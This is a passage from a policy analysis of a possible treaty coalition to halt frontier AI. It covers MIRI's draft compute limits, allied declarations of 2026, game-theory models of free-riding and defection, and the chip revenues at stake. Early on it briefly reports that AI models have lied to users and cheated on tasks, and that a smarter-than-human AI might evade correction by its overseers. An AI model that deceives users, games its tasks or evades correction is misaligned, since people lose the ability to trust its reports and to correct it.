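# Defection, Free-Riding and Divergent Interests Among Allies in a Coalition to Halt Frontier AI

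## What is an AI halt coalition, and what would its members have to do?

An AI halt coalition is a group of states that have agreed not to develop artificial intelligence beyond a set limit and that hold one another to the agreement. The limit covers new, more powerful general-purpose systems. People could keep using existing models, and firms could keep building narrow systems for jobs such as driving a car or reading a medical scan. No government has joined such a coalition, and its rules exist only in proposals. By late November 2026, governments had gone no further than declarations about supply chains and a loose American and Chinese promise of "guardrails".

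*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers believe that advanced AI could end human life. The draft is a useful example of what a halt might require of an American ally, although the coalition it proposes is not a bloc of US allies.

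### Why anyone proposes a halt

Scher and colleagues fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their concern starts with how developers build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers use an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings until a model does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. No one can tell from these settings what goals the model will pursue in a new situation. Developers have already seen models lie to users and cheat on tasks, despite their best efforts to prevent it. If the same method produces an AI that can outthink its overseers, they may be unable to correct a flaw in its goals.

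Experts disagree about how likely that is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at all tasks. Such opinions are weak evidence about the odds, but somewhat better evidence that any government considering a halt will hear conflicting advice.

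The danger calls for a treaty partly because nobody gains much by stopping alone. By the paper's 2025 estimate, a pause by the United States would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause, not enforced elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Timing also matters, because once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, inspectors have to police everything people do with it, which is far harder than policing the large training runs that create such models.

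The weakest part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues is probably the length of the halt, which could last decades. Some developers hope that AI systems will soon do the safety research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems capable of helping may not be trustworthy enough to rely on. A government that disagreed with this judgement could reasonably sign a milder treaty or none.

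### What members would forbid, monitor and allow

Scher and colleagues would limit compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Ideally a halt would limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their proposal counts the arithmetic steps in a training run, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, and sets these rules.

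| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Members must prevent it |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Members must prevent it |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance notice, approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Holding linked chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |
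| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large chip clusters |
| Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery | Allowed and encouraged |

The ceiling is lower than the word "halt" suggests, because firms would have to give up training runs of a size they had already carried out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. They justify the low ceiling by pointing to a trend in which better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. If that trend continued, a run at the ceiling in two years would match one that takes nine times as much compute today, so models would keep improving even under a ceiling set at the current frontier.

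The chip rule helps enforce the training rule, because an owner who stayed under the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many, since sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster in their territory and bring it into a declared facility.

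Compute limits alone would not be enough, because better methods get more out of the same chips, so the draft also restricts research. Members would have to control or prohibit work on better ways of training general-purpose models, on training spread across many unmonitored sites, on faster AI chips and on better ways of making them. The last two restrictions would extend beyond AI laboratories to the Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms that supply the chip industry. Chip production could continue but would be tracked, starting with the fabrication of processors and of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. The treaty's governing council could cap how many AI chips the world makes in a year.

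Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose them for the AI of 2025, when they thought just running existing models could not speed up the arrival of superintelligence much. That assumption becomes less reliable the later a halt begins, because the models left in use will be more capable.

### Who would run it, and how states would join

Two bodies would run MIRI's treaty. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking what they are used for, keeping the list of approved training methods and proposing changes to the limits. It could also grant exceptions that let a member do what others may not. Under the draft, these could cover self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, which could exceed even the 10²⁴ ceiling under supervision.

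An Executive Council sits above the technical body. Its two initial members, the United States and China, act by consensus, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. They appoint its head and must both approve any "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice to a site where someone suspects cheating. They can also amend the treaty between themselves, while other members can suggest amendments that the Council need not adopt. Scher and colleagues expect some states with particular leverage over AI to negotiate seats on the Council, but an ally that failed to do so would have to follow rules set by the United States and China.

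The draft treaty aims at worldwide membership but has no article on how a state accedes. The incentive to join is access to AI chips. Only members may operate large AI chip clusters, and trade in AI chips is presumed approved between members and presumed refused to buyers outside. Members may also sanction a state that stays out. If members have credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence, they may as a last resort sabotage or bomb the facilities involved.

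The treaty is designed to deter members from leaving. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A country with a big chip industry would lose that industry by leaving. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its statehood, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

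### A coalition of rivals or a coalition of allies

*The Coalition* (MIRI, 2025) proposes a coalition led by two adversaries. It compares this arrangement to the wartime partnership between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, who distrusted one another but cooperated because they feared something else more. Such partnerships form when leaders see the threat plainly, and MIRI concedes that leaders do not yet see the threat from AI that way.

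The other form starts with the United States and adds states that already cooperate with it: the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf states. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a coalition of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted its members to secure the chip supply chain, keep adversaries from getting the best hardware and use the time to build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues class the essay with plans to race ahead while slowing opponents. An allied halt would have Amodei's membership, at least until China joined, but would adopt something like MIRI's limits.

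One practical reason to start with allies is that their companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Governments that control those firms could deny hardware to outsiders while they built a system for inspecting one another. MIRI's list of things to do now includes keeping advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries.

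The six-month estimate weakens the case for an allied halt. If China's laboratories keep working, such a halt may add little safety relative to what members give up, and every member will know it. China also has its own chip industry, which is still behind but growing. The two forms of halt therefore put different pressures on an ally. In MIRI's version, China is bound by the same limits as the ally, but the ally has little say over them. In an allied version, the ally might have more say, but it would give up income and ambitions while the strongest competitor gave up nothing.

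### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

The allied group closest to this subject is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group after its second summit in June 2026. Bean defends the initiative but reports the complaint that it is non-binding and centred on the United States.

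The purpose of Pax Silica conflicts with a halt. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, presented it at the Hudson Institute in January 2026 as part of winning the AI race. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a statement that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

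On 15 November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The text, which appears in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge and equipment that go into AI hardware, together with the infrastructure around it, such as ports, power and communications. The signatories also propose five working groups on subjects ranging from "pro-innovation" policy to security. They accept no limit on anyone's training runs, research or chips, and they set up no inspectors.

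The declaration and MIRI's draft use "superintelligence" to mean different things. In the declaration, "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI of any kind, as a footnote explains for signatories that still say "AI". MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The signatories have promised to guard the supply chain for AI in general, which would also supply anyone trying to build superintelligence as MIRI defines it.

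The ten also do not include all the states that an allied halt would need. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the European Union did not sign on the day, though Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to follow within the week, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising what VOA (2026) paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings".

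Washington and Beijing have even less in writing. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, however, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that their mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they would draw up "joint guardrails, the two of us", a phrase that left out the allies who had signed his declaration five days earlier. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

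The one specific point came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi both wanted a human involved in any major military operation. He added that competition for AI supremacy would continue and that American laboratories had to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The understanding concerns how armies use AI and does nothing to stop either country from building more powerful systems.

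### Four kinds of strain

If governments ever agreed to a halt, disputes among the members would follow. People tend to call all of these disputes cheating, though they are of four different kinds.

**Free-riding** means enjoying the safety that a halt provides while bearing less than one's share of the burden. A member with no AI laboratory and no chip plant might welcome the halt but refuse to help compensate Korean memory makers for lost orders, which would break no rule. MIRI's draft builds in a little free-riding, since only Executive Council members pay for the regular budget.

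**Defection** means breaking the agreement while still a member, openly or in secret. For example, a government might let a favoured firm train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in an undeclared data centre while reporting that it is complying. This is covert continuation, the form of defection that inspectors are there to catch. A state that gives its twelve months' notice and surrenders its chips has withdrawn rather than defected.

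**Exception-seeking** stays within the rules. A member might ask the technical body to let its national champion, the company it favours as its leader in a field, train a medical model above the ceiling. The request may be sincere, but the model might turn out to be good at much else, and other members with national champions would soon ask for the same exception.

The last kind is **disagreement about the risk**. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely might openly argue for raising the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP at the treaty's review conference, held every three years, and might still pay its full share in the meantime. MIRI expects such doubt even in Washington or Beijing. *The Coalition* treats as plausible a scenario in which one of the two is fairly sure of the danger, the other is only worried enough to hesitate, and the remaining states range from support to outright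 hostility.

Different motives call for different remedies. Inspectors can find a hidden data centre, but they can't persuade a government that sincerely doubts the case for a halt. Compensation may win over a government that resents its losses, though not one that intends to cheat anyway. In practice the motives will mix. An ally that lobbies for a higher ceiling on AI development may believe its own case and also have a leading national company ready to build up to the new limit.

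## Why would a state break a halt that protects it?

A state might break a halt because most of its protection comes from the other members' compliance, but it bears the burden of complying itself. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mainly in relation to armies and pollution. Applying their work to an AI halt requires inference, and the only hard numbers come from NATO's defence budgets.

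### Why shared safety invites free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem its standard form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote that unless a group is small, or something compels or rewards its members, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

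Olson's argument concerns public goods, which people can enjoy without contributing to them, and which one more person can enjoy with little or no loss to the rest. National defence is the usual example. A halt would also provide a public good, because a coalition that prevented a catastrophe would protect every country from it, including those that had given up nothing.

Olson made an exception for small groups, and a coalition of ten or thirty governments is small compared with a trade union or a nation of taxpayers. In a small group, one member may benefit enough to make contributing worthwhile. It will still contribute too little, because it considers only its own share of the benefit.

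### When each member's restraint adds a little safety

Suppose a halt coalition has ten identical members. A member that complies gives up income and ambitions worth 3.5 units, but makes every member, itself included, safer by an amount worth 1 unit. If all ten comply, each gains safety worth 10 units, for a net gain of 6.5.

A member that breaks the rules saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 unit of safety that its own restraint gave it, so it gains 2.5 however many others comply. If nine others comply, for example, it gets 9 by cheating and 6.5 by complying. Every other member has the same incentive, and if they all cheat, each gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

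Governments can, however, sign treaties. A treaty between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to stay in, because no court or police force can make it stay. *A Theory of International Cooperation*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1998), models how many countries would sign such a treaty. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders choose for themselves. The number of signatories depends on the ratio of the cost of complying to the benefit that one member's compliance gives each member, and it settles at the smallest whole number above that ratio. Here the ratio is 3.5, so four countries sign.

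| Countries complying | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | –0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Among ten countries, a halt by only three would leave each of the three worse off, so they would not comply. If four comply, each gains 0.5 units. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop complying and the leaver would get 0. A fifth country would not join, because it would get 1.5 units as a member and already gets 4 as an outsider. Each outsider gets eight times as much as each member, and the ten countries together get 26 units, compared with 65 if all of them complied.

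An example published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives a similar answer with a different set-up. Ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut, rather than simply whether to comply. The stable treaty has three members and delivers about 12 per cent of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

Barrett's most discouraging result is that treaties keep the most members when countries gain the least from full compliance. If the cost of complying rises from 3.5 to 9.5, all ten countries stay in the treaty, but each gains only 0.5. If the cost falls to 1.5, full compliance would be worth 8.5 to each country, but only two stay in. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) had already tried two other models and concluded from both that such agreements can do little to improve matters.

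These models treat countries as identical, though Barrett points out that real ones are not. He also assumes that signatories keep their word and that every country can see what the others do. In an actual halt, a government could sign, take credit for signing and secretly keep developing frontier AI, so the temptation to cheat is probably stronger than the models suggest.

### Why models of two rivals do not settle the matter for allies

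*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a two-player game to set out a view it opposes, that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. In the paper's illustration, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the likely winner, and that each side can influence whether the other races. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest.

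They may be right about Washington and Beijing, but a group of allies differs from a pair of rivals in at least three ways.

Large groups find it harder than pairs to punish a cheat. Two countries can keep each other honest if each stops complying when the other cheats and resumes only once the cheat has made amends. Suppose one of the ten members above cheats, then offers to make up for it by complying for a round while the other nine suspend their own compliance. During that round each of the nine gets only 1, the benefit of the cheat's restraint. Each would get 6.5 if they overlooked the breach and all ten kept complying, so they would rather overlook it, and the cheat knows that. With these payoffs, the threat to suspend compliance is believable only in a coalition of up to four. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, sees a "huge qualitative difference"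 between games with two players and games with three.

Allies also need one another. In a study of alliances discussed below, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser contrast alliances with competing companies, which gain when a rival goes bankrupt. An alliance usually loses when a member leaves, especially if that member ends up helping the other side. A halt coalition that expelled the Netherlands would lose control over ASML's machines, so the Dutch might not take a threat of expulsion very seriously.

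Finally, rivals and allies have different reasons to cheat. Supporters of racing expect the winner to gain lasting military dominance over the loser. An ally such as Britain or Japan would more probably train a secret model for income, a stronger voice in the alliance or insurance in case its allies let it down than to dominate the United States. These motives make cheating less rewarding, but they also make the other members more willing to forgive it.

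### What NATO's budgets show about large and small allies

Real allies vary in size, and size affects who pays. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two countries facing the same enemy, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis places a higher value on each extra unit of defence because it has more to protect, so it buys more. Once Big Atlantis has bought all it wants, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis buys some because free protection leaves it with more money to spend, but Big Atlantis's share of the cost is still larger than its share of the benefits.

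Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether NATO members with larger economies spent a larger share of their national product on defence, using 1964 figures for 14 countries. The United States, with the largest economy, spent 9.0 per cent, while Luxembourg, with the smallest, spent 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between economic size and share spent on defence was 0.49 in 1964 and 0.635 in 1960, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Both results were statistically significant, and the 1964 pattern held when Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for differences in income per head.

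Portugal fits badly, since it had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of it on defence, 7.7 per cent. The likely reason, which Olson and Zeckhauser mention elsewhere in the article, is that Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola for its own purposes and not NATO's. Without Portugal, the same calculation on their 1964 table gives a correlation of about 0.73, although excluding a case after seeing that it doesn't fit is a poor way to confirm a theory.

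The better evidence comes from NATO's pipelines and supply depots. Members paid for these by agreed percentages, so each bore a fixed part of any extra cost. The correlation with size reversed (to –0.538), with smaller countries tending to contribute a larger share of their income. This may be partly because the facilities were in continental Europe and ended up belonging to the host countries, most of which were small. Still, a lack of public spirit among small countries can't easily explain why the same allies behaved differently under a different payment rule.

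Researchers have since qualified the theory. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993), a survey of the next quarter-century of work, covers the original model and a "joint product" model, in which a country's army produces both safety for the alliance and benefits that only the country itself enjoys, as Portugal's did. The larger these private benefits are, the less a small ally relies on a large one. The correlation across 14 countries in the early 1960s therefore need not hold for other alliances.

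In NATO, American soldiers can stand in for Danish soldiers, but in a halt, an American laboratory that stops work cannot make up for a Korean one that continues. The comparison with NATO therefore applies only to the parts of a halt that one ally can supply for another, such as paying inspectors, compensating chip firms or funding safety research. The experience with the pipelines suggests that smaller members would contribute more if everyone paid by formula.

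Private benefits could also help hold a halt together. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment and misuse, so governments might support it even if they weren't worried about AI escaping control. A government with its own reasons to comply would be less tempted to leave the effort to others.

### When one breach is enough to ruin a halt

For some public goods, the amount everyone enjoys equals the smallest amount anyone provides. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, called this the weakest-link rule. Other contributions, such as soldiers or pollution cuts, add up.

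The ten identical members again each give up 3.5 by complying, but this time the halt is worth 10 to each member if all ten comply and nothing to anyone if even one does not. While the other nine comply, a member gets 6.5 by complying and 0 by cheating, so no member has a reason to cheat first. If another member has already cheated, complying means giving up 3.5 for nothing, and it is better to stop. Full compliance and complete collapse are therefore both stable, meaning that no government can do better by changing course alone.

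Whether a member complies therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to all the others complying. Complying is worth 10*p* – 3.5 and breaking the rules is worth 0, so it should comply when *p* is above 35 per cent.

The 35 per cent is harder to reach than it may sound, because it is the chance that all nine governments comply. If each decides independently, a member has to be about 89 per cent sure of each one, since 0.89 to the ninth power is about 0.35. A member that was 80 per cent sure of each would put the chance that all nine comply at only 13 per cent. The confidence a member needs in each partner rises with the size of the coalition, from about 70 per cent in a coalition of four to about 95 per cent in a coalition of twenty.

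In practice, governments would watch and copy one another. If they tended to comply or cheat together, a member could be less sure of each one and still be 35 per cent sure that all would comply. But it would need more confidence if another member's cheating could harm it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more readily when they would lose little if others took advantage of them. Suppose a member loses a further 10 when it complies and another cheats, because it falls behind in a technology that is decisive in war and business. It would then need a 67.5 per cent chance that everyone complied, or about 96 per cent for each of the nine.

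Members may also disagree about how strict the halt should be. Hirshleifer (1985) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that when a shared good depends on the smallest contribution, two unequal partners end up at the level preferred by the one that wants less. If one government wants to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and another will go no lower than 10²⁶, the first gains no safety by holding to its stricter limit, so the coalition ends up at 10²⁶.

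Experiments offer some encouragement. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding is lowest when the smallest contribution decides the result (a "weakest-link" good) and highest when only the largest one counts. However, the players moved in turn, so the second knew what the first had done, and governments in a halt could not rely on knowing this. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* studied weakest-link goods whose contributors know only their own costs, and found several stable outcomes, of which even the best was inefficient.

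Unlike a halt, safety research may need only one laboratory to succeed, because its solution could serve everybody. Members might all comply with the halt and still leave others to fund the research it was meant to allow time for.

### Fear of allies

What one ally expects of another also depends on the rest of their relationship. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes how allies fear both abandonment, when a partner fails to support them in need, and entrapment, when a partner drags them into a conflict they did not choose. Martin Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, illustrates entrapment with Germany before the First World War, whose support encouraged Austria-Hungary to make humiliating demands of Serbia. Committing firmly to its allies makes a state harder to abandon but easier to entrap.

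A halt could make an ally fear both being abandoned and being drawn into a conflict. After closing its most advanced projects, Japan might worry that the United States would resume work and leave it without competitive models. It might also worry about having to back an attack on another country's data centre, which MIRI's draft allows as a last resort. Secretly keeping a small research team going would be a natural way to guard against abandonment, but it would violate the halt, and an ally that found out could easily take it for a plan to get ahead.

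Snyder thought this dilemma was worse when there were several great powers than when there were two, as in the Cold War. AI has two leading powers, but the dilemma may still be worse than it was then, because an ally today can download a capable Chinese model and run it at home, which gives it more freedom to drift away than Belgium had in 1984.

Some breaches might seem justified to the government that commits them. Rubin (2026) argues that a state may refuse to defend an ally if it has good reason to think the ally is about to entrap it and has no other way to reduce the danger. Rubin is writing about military defence, but a government that wanted to leave a halt without notice could borrow the argument.

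### Which kind of halt would an AI halt be?

MIRI's position implies that a state that broke an AI halt would endanger itself along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues say that the halt must cover all countries, because otherwise the less cautious ones will carry on towards superintelligence. They expect other states to sign once they understand the danger, which makes sense on that assumption. They also report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen without him, which is how a participant reasons once everyone expects the others not to stop.

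By their own estimates, even a pause by one or two countries would buy some time, so it is less clear that the halt is all or nothing. If a little extra time is worth something, each country that stops adds to the benefit, and the halt has all the free-riding problems of Barrett's treaties. If making advanced AI safe would take decades, a year or two may be worth very little, and the halt is closer to all or nothing. Which model fits better therefore depends partly on how hard the safety research is, which experts dispute.

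The effect of cheating depends on who cheats and how far a secret project could get before inspectors noticed it. A member with few chips could break the rules for a year without much effect, but a year of cheating by the United States would have a significant effect.

A government will decide based on its own estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is wrong. Suppose the other nine members are complying, and a government thinks its own secret project has a probability *q* of ruining the halt for everyone. Complying is worth 6.5 to it, which is the 10 it gains from safety minus the 3.5 it gives up by complying. Cheating is worth 10 × (1 – *q*), because it avoids giving up the 3.5 but loses the safety if the project ruins the halt. The government should comply if *q* is at least 35 per cent and cheat if it is lower. Two governments in the same coalition with the same facts could therefore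 have opposite incentives because they disagree about the risk.

The 35 per cent is what the government gives up by complying, divided by what it stands to lose in a disaster. If the second were a hundred times the first, a 1 per cent chance of disaster would be enough to make cheating a bad idea. Scher and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who put it at 10 to 25 per cent. Those figures are for AI in general, and the odds for a single secret project would be lower. Even so, a government that took them seriously and counted human extinction among the possible losses would have a strong reason to comply, while one that put the chance at one in a hundred thousand would not.

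At the extreme, a government might halt without a treaty. Barrett argues that the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was easier to agree on because the benefits far outweighed the costs. Every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country had done so. Similarly, a government convinced that its own laboratories were about to build something uncontrollable would stop them if it thought this would noticeably lower the risk.

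A government that believes in the danger and sincerely wants a halt could still break it because it expects a sceptical partner to break it first. Suppose it is certain that eight members will comply but thinks the ninth, which doubts the case for a halt, has a 30 per cent chance of complying. The chance that everyone complies is then 30 per cent, below the 35 per cent the government needs to keep complying, so it should stop complying too.

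The other members could leave the sceptic out if its industry were too small to matter, or weaken the rules until it was willing to follow them. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that an environmental agreement can have many members if they cooperate only partly, and Barrett prefers "broad but shallow" treaties for problems such as climate change. For AI, a higher ceiling might keep every ally in and still gain some time. But if MIRI is right about the danger, that would probably not be enough, because models would keep improving under the ceiling.

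## What would the Netherlands, Japan, Korea and Taiwan lose in chip sales?

A halt could cost these four countries most of what they earn from AI chips if it stops production, or fairly little if it only restricts how the chips are used. TSMC took in about $32 billion between July and September 2026 from the business category that includes AI chips. Company results from October 2026 show how much the firms earn, but the effect of a halt on those earnings has to be inferred.

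### How four countries make one chip

AI chips are made by printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light, and the most advanced patterns need the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that ASML sells. ASML's income depends on how many factories its customers plan to build. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that customers kept raising their forecasts, mainly because of AI investment, and that some were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030 (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion this year (CNA, *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand*, 2026), compared with €28.3 billion in 2024 (Investor.bg, *Поръчките на ASML надминаха очакванията, докато AI надпреварата подкрепя търсенето*, 2025).

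Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and materials used before and after chips are printed. Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, Advantest makes machines that test finished chips, and Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco are the largest makers of wafers. Japan's exposure is harder to measure with one number, because it is spread over many firms that also serve makers of ordinary chips. Japan is also exposed as an investor. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11 per cent on 14 September, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). OpenAI had also ruled out a stock-market listing this year, so the calls for a slowdown may not explain the whole fall.

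In Taiwan, TSMC makes the processors and packages them, mounting each one beside its memory. High-performance computing, a category broader than AI, brought in 68 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC plans another 13 advanced fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of its October earnings call.

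The memory comes mainly from Korea. SK hynix holds almost half the world market for high-bandwidth memory and says demand is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Korea's Samsung Electronics forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would rise by more than 780 per cent from a year earlier, as The Straits Times reported in *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). SK hynix (2026) announced a record quarter on 27 October. The next day the Kospi, Korea's main share index, had its biggest rise since July, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

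| Country and firm | Sales, July–September 2026 | Outlook | What AI explains | Weight in the stock market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: ASML | €11.7 billion | €44–45 billion for 2026 | The main reason customers are raising their forecasts | Europe's most valuable company in October 2025; shares up over 50% in 2026 | International Business Times, CNA, Investor.bg |
| Japan: Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Shin-Etsu and others | – | – | – | SoftBank, an AI investor, fell 11% on 14 September | Los Angeles Times |
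| Korea: SK hynix | 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion) | Demand above supply through 2030 | AI demand for memory has raised prices | Kospi up 6.6% on 28 October, with SK hynix up 10.9% and Samsung 9.0% | SK hynix, Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Taiwan: TSMC | $46.7 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion for October–December | At most 68% of revenue | Shares up nearly 60% in 2026 | Market Business News, The Straits Times |

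Korea's chip income may be the easiest to lose, because so much of it depends on high prices. SK hynix's selling prices for DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose by a high-twenties percentage in a single quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). The company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, so its costs were about 21.3 trillion. If it sold the same amount of memory at half the price, sales would fall to 52.3 trillion won and operating profit to 31 trillion, a drop of 63 per cent. That would still be nearly three times the 11.4 trillion won it made a year earlier.

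Governments share in these profits through tax. If Seoul collected 25% of SK hynix's operating profit, it would receive about 21 trillion won for one quarter. The actual tax would depend on deductions and on other gains and losses.

### Would a halt have to limit chips at all?

A halt could in principle leave chip sales alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that a government could require AI companies to use all their compute for inference (running existing models for customers), for which they would still need chips. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in developing new models would bring no "material slowdown" in growth because companies could keep serving customers with current models.

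Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, was more concerned. He told the French news agency AFP that chipmakers would "feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because laboratories slowed their work on new models. Nvidia's shares fell only 3 per cent and AMD's 4 per cent on 14 September, but that may be because investors doubted that a pause would happen.

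There is also a safety reason to limit chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep adding compute while they comply with a pause, a country that then cheats will catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. A country that had a million such chips and hid a tenth of them from inspectors could finish a similar run in about five months. If its stock doubled during the halt, the hidden tenth could finish in about two and a half months, and inspectors would have half as long to notice.

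This problem gives a halt coalition a reason to control chip production as well as training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes plans that limit access to large quantities of advanced chips, and others that monitor how owners use them. Under monitoring, chipmakers could keep selling if inspectors could be trusted to catch cheating. The less the coalition trusted its inspectors, the more it would have to rely on restricting production.

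### If factories stopped making AI chips

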